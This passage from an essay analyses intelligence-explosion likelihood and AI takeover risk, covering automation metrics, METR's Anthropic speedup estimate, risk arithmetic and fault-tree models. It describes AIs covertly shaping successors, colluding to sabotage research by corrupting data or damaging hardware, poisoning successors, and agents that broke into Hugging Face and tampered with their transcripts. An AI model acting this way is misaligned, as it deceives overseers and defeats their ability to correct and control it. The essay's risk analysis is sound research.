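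One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. β represents this effect, which does not by itself stop the loop. The 18-fold increase amounts to about four doublings of research effort over four decades, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the technology. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the price of computing, though they warn that these may be too high. Money for research also pays for equipment, and a software loop would have to work without a growing stock of computers. Chips are therefore a poor example of progress stopping for lack of ideas, but they don't show that software would do as well.

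Bottlenecks are another reason, because if one necessary task stays slow, speeding up the others helps only so much. If humans must do 10% of the work, the tasks follow one another, and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes only ten times as fast. That limit rises if AI takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both making AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. If each fourfold improvement in AI halves that share, the limit rises from 10 times the original speed to 20 and then 40. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will need humans the longest, so Thorstad's doubt remains reasonable.

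He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady improvements at tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. Ord's discussion of chess ratings offers a reply, which is that ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but on a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it, because the feedback loop depends on how much research a more capable system gets done. Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as useful as having twice as many researchers, and say there is hardly any evidence either way.

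Finally, Thorstad points to physical limits, including the supply of energy and the size of transistors. Nearly everyone who models an explosion accepts that there is a limit. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above human ability, because humans are presumably just the first animals clever enough to do science, and because the first AI to automate research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but we can infer little from them about how quickly AI could improve.

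Thorstad is right that the evidence for long, sustained acceleration is thin. Most estimates of the returns have wide ranges that include 1, and they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. But his arguments are stronger against a process that accelerates through dozens of doublings than against one that speeds up for a year or two.

### How much growth the risk argument needs

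The risk argument requires only that AI get far enough ahead of people, or improve too quickly for them to correct its faults, not that its ability become infinite. Ord notes that research could be dangerously fast even if AI made it a constant ten times as fast, which would bring a decade of progress at the human pace each year without changing the shape of the progress curve.

In the short run, the size of the initial speedup can matter more than whether the returns are above 1. Eth and Davidson describe a loop with returns of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. The table compares it with the earlier accelerating example, in which the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 13% less time than the last.

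| Course of progress | Doublings after 1 year | Doublings after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: one doubling every 6 months | 2 | 6 |
| Fast start, then slowing down | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Slow start, then speeding up toward an asymptote | 2.2 | 10.8 |

The loop that speeds up doesn't overtake the one that slows down until about month 32. By then, the slowing loop has improved software more than 300-fold. In its first year, the slowing loop improves software about 45-fold, which would take almost three years at the steady pace. So even though its returns are below 1, it arguably compresses years of progress into months, as Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion requires.

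Someone who puts the returns at 0.7 can't set P(explosion) to zero on that basis alone. They also need to estimate how much faster research would become when AI took it over, and how long the extra speed would last. Both estimates are still needed if the returns are put at 1.5, because an asymptote four years away would leave people much more time to respond than a 45-fold improvement in the first year.

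## Judge how far AI research has been automated

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, so assessors no longer have to derive the initial speedup from a formula alone. The figures measure different things, but people often cite one as if it were another.

| Measure | Latest figure for Anthropic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% (May 2026) | Whether the code matters |
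| Share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% (August 2026) | Whether the remaining work sets the pace |
| Speed of progress compared with the past | About twice as fast (October 2026) | How much of this AI caused, and whether it will last |
| Whether the speed keeps rising | No reliable figure | Nearly everything |

Only research progress that keeps accelerating would show an intelligence explosion. A company could let AI write all its code and then progress at a constant rate, twice as fast as before, for decades.

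Anthropic itself reported the shares of code and research work, which Chan and colleagues compiled in a September 2026 paper. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). The speed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

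### What the code share measures

AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Programmers' work has clearly changed, but the share of code written by AI is weak evidence about the speed of research. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

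The amount of code is also a poor guide. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested several reasons why AI could multiply the amount of code without a matching increase in research. AI might use more than twice as many lines to do the same job, and much of its output might be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers might also produce some code for fun. Suppose a team writes eight times as much code as it used to. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the team has four times as much working software. If three-quarters of that software is low-stakes extra code worth a tenth as much as the rest, the total value is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times what it was.

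Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't settle how far AI research has been automated. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Even a perfect measure of staff productivity would not show how fast research is progressing, because research also needs computing power. Estimates of how much more productive staff must become before overall progress doubles vary widely. METR guessed about 3.5 times in its July note. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5, and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as giving about 8. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take roughly ten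 times the boost it was seeing, which implies about 40.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. With a fixed amount of computing power, let

speed of progress = (staff productivity)^*a*.

Each guess then implies a value of *a*, and with it a different result if staff became a hundred times as productive.

| Productivity needed to double the speed | Implied *a* | Speed if productivity rises 100-fold |
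|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 0.55 | 13 times |
| 5 times | 0.43 | 7 times |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 5 times |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 2.4 times |

Very productive staff could make more than a decade of progress in a year if METR's guess is right, but they would little more than double the pace of progress if Anthropic's is.

### How much research AI does by itself

The share of research work that AI does with little supervision is more informative, because research involves more than code. It rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed in this way would require AI to do half the work. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, if AI has mostly taken over work that wasn't delaying the research.

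The March and August figures fit very different forecasts. If AI's share of the work keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month, it will reach 90% by about September 2027. If the rise follows an S-curve, which starts and ends slowly, it will reach 90% in January 2027. The figures would also fit a curve that levels off at 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of the year. Todd's extrapolation is a reasonable reading of a steep rise, but the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the ones AI has taken over so far.

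Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI's progress in engineering is easier to document. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days. They also extend METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will handle projects that take people several months.

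Choosing what to investigate is more central to research, and some evidence suggests that AI can help with it. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. In an early experiment, an automated system generated research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

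Choosing experiments better would ease a shortage of computing power, because a lab that wastes fewer experiments learns more from the same chips. But picking the best of several ideas is easier than deciding which problem a company should work on for the next year.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their main finding was that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tasks matches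 ability in the wider world.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for the choice of method, and other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

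The estimated speedup also depends heavily on when the analyst assumes the trend changed. In the spring, Anthropic calculated how much faster its scores were rising after particular models. Assuming the change came at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. Assuming it came one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. The later date leaves fewer models to average over, so one very good release has a larger effect.

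METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this. If progress is now twice as fast, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase, and other changes for the remaining 20. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That counts against a much larger model as the cause, which was one of the explanations that Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had found more plausible than a large rise in researchers' productivity.

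The estimate also helps in choosing between the guesses about productivity. If AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.8 and staff are four times as productive, *a* is about 0.42, close to the 0.43 that Redwood Research's guess implies. Anthropic's guess would be right only if staff were about 23 times as productive. The comparison is rough because the fourfold figure predates METR's visit and may be wrong.

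Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Those are close to the quantities an assessor would need for the models of a self-improvement loop.

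*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the analysis behind it, this finding is expert testimony and deserves less weight than a result that others can test. There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The result seems to have surprised METR, whose team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

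Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In August the company described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter in practice for the risk, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further below 2 than it was.

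METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. The current speedup therefore comes from people and AI working together, and its size is weak evidence of what would happen if the people were no longer needed.

### Whether the speed keeps rising

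*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of the same facts. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described. Others see ordinary progress in tools, with AI used inside a process that people direct, and compare it to the change from paper to spreadsheets. Spreadsheets made accountants much faster, but they did not lead to ever-faster development of new spreadsheets.

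An invented example shows why a year of data may not settle the matter. Three companies each make as much progress in twelve months as would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace. The first works at a steady 1.9 times the old speed. The second starts at the old speed and accelerates evenly to 2.8 times that speed by the end of the year. The third jumps to 2.8 times the old speed when it adopts a new tool, then slows evenly back to the old speed as the easy gains run out.

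| Company | Progress last year | Progress next year if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.9 years' worth | 1.9 years' worth |
| Accelerating | 1.9 years' worth | 3.7 years' worth |
| Slowing | 1.9 years' worth | 1 year's worth |

Halfway through the first year, the accelerating and slowing companies differ by less than half a year's progress. One unusually strong model release could hide that difference, since there would be only a handful of releases to compare. All three companies might be improving themselves recursively by the definition Ord uses, which includes cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress and cases where the gains soon fade.

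Mowshowitz reports published estimates of Anthropic's speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for a newer Haiku model, and then 1.9 from METR. These figures do not form a consistent series over time, because the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data rather than from measuring the same thing later. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the pace.

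Benchmarks are becoming less useful just when assessors need them to detect a change in the speed of progress. Anthropic reports that on one test of reproducing published research results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the maximum useful score fifteen months later. After that, even large improvements would not show up on the test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure in METR's own evaluations of public models.

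Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In its filing for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, says she thinks the company already has. Her article also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is disputed, and meeting a threshold based on speed would not settle that.

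Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment has already led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and that the doubled pace is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The revised forecasts rest on METR's estimate, so they are not separate confirmation for an assessor who has already counted it.

### From partial to full automation

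Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI took over all the research, one company could have about 20 million artificial researchers. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs about as much to run as today's systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, the company could run 200,000. That is still far more than the thousands of people who work at the leading companies, so the conclusion that automation would greatly enlarge the workforce is fairly robust.

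Their projection that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation is less certain. It assumes that returns to research effort stay at their historical level through about 8.5 doublings, which would make software about 360 times as good, and that computing power and data don't limit progress. If returns fell below 1 after three doublings, software would still be eight times as good, but the pace would never reach ten times today's.

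The authors acknowledge that they are unsure what "software quality" should measure, since a program can improve by doing the same work with less compute or by doing work that no earlier program could. Existing estimates use how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently trained models run. On the other hand, the model may underestimate how much improvements in ability help, since one brilliant researcher might do what no number of mediocre ones could.

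A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts, but this works best where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The critic Eryk Salvaggio is skeptical of an intelligence explosion because of this limit. METR's estimate is compatible with his view because it covers only well-specified tasks.

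Salvaggio's objection is strongest against the idea that faster AI research will quickly produce superintelligence in every field. Improvements in biology, for example, may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory work. The objection is weaker against a software loop, because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. The loop could therefore speed up within AI research while other abilities lagged, as Chalmers allowed.

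Field and colleagues found that most of the researchers they interviewed considered automated AI research an urgent danger, but the researchers disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether recursive improvement would lead to an explosion. Many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, and AI research has a history of failing to deliver on huge promises. Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2025, mostly or entirely before the acceleration that METR measured, so the interviews can't show how many of the doubters would change their minds today.

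### Signs to watch for

A sign is informative if it would be much more likely when an explosion is coming than when one is not. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software explosion. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Leading companies are still adding staff and chips, so nobody has yet observed whether progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

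| Observation | Effect on the probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating while staff and computing power stay level | Large increase |
| Software efficiency doubles several times, more quickly each time | Increase, especially if computing power is growing no faster than before |
| AI chooses research directions and manages major training runs without close supervision | Increase, because fewer slow human tasks remain |
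| The time between generations of leading models keeps shrinking | Increase, until it reaches a minimum |
| AI takes over much more of the research but the speed hardly changes | Decrease, because something else is limiting progress |
| Progress slows as soon as growth in computing power slows | Decrease |
| Gains remain confined to tasks with checkable answers | Small decrease for a software loop, larger for general superintelligence |
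| AI's share of code rises from 80% to 95% | Almost none |

Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 40%. A year in which AI progress accelerates while staff and computing stay level might have a 60% chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing such a year would raise the estimate to 80%. A rise to 95% in the share of code written by AI might have a 95% chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 90% chance otherwise, so seeing it would raise the estimate only to 41%.

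The most useful thing to follow in the coming year may be how much research speeds up as AI does more of it. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be five times as fast. If a company reached 80% and its research was only twice as fast as before, that would be the skeptics' best evidence so far, however impressive the company's models were.

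## Combine the estimates and test whether they are independent

Even if such evidence settled whether an explosion is coming, it would not settle the risk of takeover. People who argue about how much the explosion matters are often answering different questions:

1. Does the argument for the risk need an explosion as a premise?
2. Does an explosion change the probability of takeover?
3. Do the same safeguards work with and without one?

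An argument need not assume an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith's doesn't, even if an explosion would make its conclusion much more likely. Whether safeguards would still work during an explosion is a separate question. Safety testing every new model could help at any speed of development, or it could become useless once new models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

### The total risk and the explosion's share of it

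The probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose an explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and takeover has a 20% chance with an explosion and a 5% chance without one. The total risk is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

Of those 12.5 percentage points, 10 come from cases with an explosion, so 80% of the risk runs through it. If the chance of an explosion is only 10%, the total is

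0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5%,

and 31% of the risk runs through the explosion. Making an explosion five times less likely has only about halved the risk. Even at a 1% chance of an explosion, the total would still be slightly above 5%. Someone who dismisses the whole risk because an explosion is unlikely is therefore assuming that the 5% is really zero, usually without arguing for it.

The table shows the total risk for different values of the two disputed figures, with takeover given an explosion fixed at 20%.

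| Chance of an explosion | Takeover without one: 0% | Takeover without one: 5% | Takeover without one: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 18.5% | 19% |

The chance of takeover without an intelligence explosion barely affects the total risk if an explosion is very likely, but determines most of it if an explosion is unlikely. People who doubt that an explosion will happen therefore have the most reason to estimate that chance.

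Preventing the explosion would also cut the risk by less than the explosion's share of it. In the first calculation, 80% of the risk comes from scenarios with an explosion. But if people prevented every explosion, the risk of takeover would fall only from 12.5% to 5%, a cut of 60%.

Even that cut assumes that the explosion *causes* the extra risk. Takeover and explosion are statistically independent only if takeover is equally likely with and without an explosion. At 20% and 5% they are dependent, but a common cause could explain this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI developers will be reckless. Reckless developers have an 80% chance of starting an explosion and a 25% chance of losing control to AI, whether or not an explosion happens. Careful developers have a 20% chance of starting an explosion and never lose control. These figures also give a 20% chance of takeover with an explosion,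 5% without one and 12.5% overall, but preventing explosions would not reduce the risk if the developers stayed just as reckless. The real reduction is probably somewhere between zero and the full cut, because competition encourages both haste and carelessness, and speed also does some harm of its own.

In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 people working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. The scenarios included a quick takeover by a superintelligence, the whimper and the bang from Christiano's essay, war and misuse. The answers divide the risk among the scenarios but don't show how large it is, since a respondent could assign half of it to a superintelligence takeover and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. And because the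 shares have to add up to 100%, one scenario's share may fall only because other dangers have come to seem more likely.

Shares can show whether someone's estimates are consistent. An explosion raises the risk only if its share of the risk is larger than its probability. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 50%, but thinks only 40% of the takeover risk runs through it, is implying that an explosion makes takeover *less* likely, which few people who give such figures would accept.

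### Why an explosion changes the odds

Ord expects more risk with an intelligence explosion for reasons to do with safety research, flawed successors and missing warnings. Much of the problem is that people do not speed up as their technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology had accelerated but people had not, it would have been as though everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

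Some defenses could keep pace better than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might help attackers and defenders about equally in cybersecurity, where most of the work is digital. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

Faster progress also reduces the number of useful warnings. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would spend four years able to do serious damage but not to take over, and that people need six months to learn from each failure. They would have time for eight rounds of learning. If progress were ten times as fast, that stage would last less than five months, and people would not have time to finish the first round.

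An explosion can also turn a small lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues worry that this could happen with a state's military research, and that rivals who expected it might strike first. A war between states could leave people less able to prevent an AI takeover.

Errors could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors while people lose the expertise to notice. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a hidden fault that it passes on. After ten generations, the newest system would have an 18% chance of carrying such a fault. If inspecting each generation cut the 2% to 0.5%, the 18% would fall to 5%. But inspection takes time, and there would be far more work to inspect. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* treats the volume of research to supervise as a central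 problem. If 2,000 people oversaw the 20 million artificial researchers that one company might run, each person would be responsible for 10,000.

On the other hand, an intelligence explosion would supply an enormous amount of labor for safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which autonomous AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If AI made safety research and capabilities research ten times as fast, each step in capability would still come with as much safety research as before. It would come with more if developers gave safety a larger share of the AI labor, and with less where safety depends on human judgment or long observation.

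The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people can hand over alignment research completely. He argues that if they start the process and then step aside, the system they started with is either aligned or not, so building it is the last alignment work that humans do. He considers automated alignment better than nothing if someone is going to start an intelligence explosion anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His argument does not apply to AI that helps human researchers while they stay in charge, though an explosion might not leave them time to work that way.

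The 20% also averages over very different outcomes. In October 2026, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different results. He distinguishes three levels: AI that stays mostly in the digital world, AI that acts directly in the physical world but reasons in ways people can follow, and AI whose thinking is beyond human understanding.

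Suppose these levels have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the chance of takeover at each level is 5%, 25% and 50%. The average is again 20%, but half of it comes from the least likely level, which is also the hardest to study. Two people could agree on the 20% and still disagree about whether better cybersecurity would help much.

### Whether an AI would build its successor

An AI might not want an intelligence explosion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear its own successor.

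Salib argues that an AI could fail to pass on its goals even if it trained its successor exactly as developers trained the original. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal and comes to value bending metal for its own sake. Its successor, trained with the same rewards, discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. From the first AI's point of view, the successor is a dangerous failure, even though it makes more paperclips.

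Training has produced mismatches of this kind in real systems. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had fewer keys than chests. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to collect keys as a goal in itself.

Salib considers other routes to improvement. An AI could copy itself, but if the copy wants to be the one that bends metal, it is a competitor. Moving to faster hardware would be safer for the AI's goals, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. A much faster mind might also develop new priorities.

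Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and aligning its successor. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

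An AI that solved alignment before it saw any danger could improve itself without stopping. Salib thinks this is unlikely, and adds that if alignment were easy enough for an AI to solve that early, people would probably solve it soon too.

The most important reply is that an intelligence explosion does not require an AI that aims for one. Companies already tell AI systems to help build better ones. Salib acknowledges that people could make AI superhuman themselves. Salib's argument also does not cover systems that are unaware of their own goals, which developers could use as tools. A model that seeks its grader's approval might also build an excellent successor because that was its assigned task.

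Conitzer tried a small version of this. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch without further help, then tried improvements when he asked. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because the small model posed no threat to the AI that made it. An AI might behave differently if it understood that its successor would replace it.

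Even then, refusing might not serve the AI's goals. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it whatever it does. If it refuses to help, the replacement has a 5% chance of sharing its goals, but if it helps, it can secretly raise that chance to 30%. It therefore has good reason to help, and doing so could produce the kind of corrupted successor that Chan and colleagues fear.

Salib's argument also requires AIs to resist improvement collectively, since an AI that refused to improve could lose out to one that didn't. He suggests that AIs might cooperate more easily than people because they could show each other their code, or because there would be only a few of them at first. They might also stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. But that would be hostile behavior, so the argument that makes an intelligence explosion less likely could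 also make a takeover without an explosion more likely.

Suppose Salib's argument lowers the chance of an explosion from 50% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. But if AIs' efforts to prevent an explosion also raise the risk of catastrophe without one from 5% to 8%, the total is 11.6%, and most of the reduction disappears. Salib agrees that catastrophe does not require self-improvement and wants regulators to focus more on the other ways it could happen.

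### What formal models add

Engineers face similar problems when they estimate the risk of an accident at a nuclear plant, and they often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes event trees, which start from a first event, such as a loss of coolant, and work forward through the success or failure of each safety system.

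Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through recursive self-improvement is possible.
2. People create an AI that can start the process.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

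Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain. If each condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the product would be about 12%. Every path in the tree requires recursive self-improvement, so the product would be zero if that were impossible, and the tree can't be used to estimate the risk of takeover without it. The tree also covers more than the risk from an intelligence explosion, since Barrett and Baum allow for self-improvement slow enough for people to intervene.

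To cover the whole risk, the tree would need an OR gate at the top and a second branch for takeover without self-improvement. The new branch could change the total a great deal, and so can the choice of gate. Barrett and Baum mark some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether preventing disaster takes one successful safety measure or several. Suppose two measures each have an independent 20% chance of failing. The risk is 4% if disaster requires both to fail, and 36% if either failure is enough.

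The tree is more useful for showing where a safeguard would work. Barrett and Baum suggest that technology to enhance human abilities would help mainly in a slow takeoff, because even enhanced people could not keep up with a fast one. Training an AI toward better goals while it improves also requires a slow takeoff. If it is possible to prove mathematically, before anyone switches the AI on, that its goals will remain stable, such a proof could help at any speed.

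*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the tree to locate three disagreements between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

| Disagreement | Bostrom | Goertzel | Condition it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people spot bad goals in time? | An AI may hide them until it is strong enough to strike | It will probably give itself away before it learns to deceive | Containment fails |
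| Can people give an AI good goals? | This is very difficult | It is harder than teaching most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard | Attempts to give it safe goals fail |
| Will an AI's goals improve by themselves? | It will protect the goals it has | Superintelligent minds may converge on shared values | It does not make its own goals safe |

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face give some support to both sides on whether people can spot bad goals. People caught the agents, as Goertzel would expect. But Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so they tried to hide before they could do it well.

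Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 1, including the one for recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable for isolating this disagreement, but they therefore assume in their risk figures that self-improvement will happen. They found that differences in expert judgment could greatly affect the total, and described their inputs as mainly illustrative.

Combining experts' estimates also requires a judgment about independence. Suppose Bostrom gave each of the three disputed conditions a 90% chance and Goertzel gave each 50% (invented figures). Multiplying each person's estimates gives 73% and 12.5%, which average to 43%. Averaging their estimates for each condition first gives 70% per condition and a product of 34%. The first method suits someone who thinks one of the two is right about everything, while the second assumes that who is right on one question is independent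 of who is right on the others. The answers are probably correlated to some extent, because an AI that is good at learning complicated things may be good at learning both human values, which Goertzel would find reassuring, and deception, which he would find worrying.

A later project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), tried to include more of the debate. Its 2022 report, by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they bear on one another, in software that can accept probabilities. In such a model, an intelligence explosion can affect several later questions without being a required step in every path. But someone has to estimate how strongly each answer depends on the others, with little data to go on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still hard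 to use directly for choosing safeguards or setting limits on acceptable risk.

### Safeguards for one case or both

Chan and colleagues propose many policies but do not sort them by whether they would help without an explosion. The table sorts the main ones this way.

| Proposal | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report how much research AI does and what limits its progress | Provides early warning | Little direct use |
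| Limit how fast AI capabilities may grow | Preserves time for oversight | Little effect on slow growth, but could prevent a sudden jump |
| Prepare to pause automated research in data centers | Could interrupt the feedback loop | Useful mainly if the research systems misbehave |
| Develop ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI | Lets rivals slow down together | Some use, because rivalry also encourages careless deployment |
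| Place outside auditors in companies and require incident reports | Helps if auditors can keep up | Helps |
| Run risky systems on isolated networks | Helps until a system finds a way out | Helps, probably for longer |
| Support alignment and safety research | Helps, especially if done in advance | Helps |
| Write emergency plans for loss of control | Essential, since there is no time to improvise | Helps |
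| Protect legal checks on government use of AI | Helps if already in place | Helps, including against gradual disempowerment |
| Use AI to speed up government decisions | Helps officials respond in time | Mixed, because it makes the state less dependent on people |

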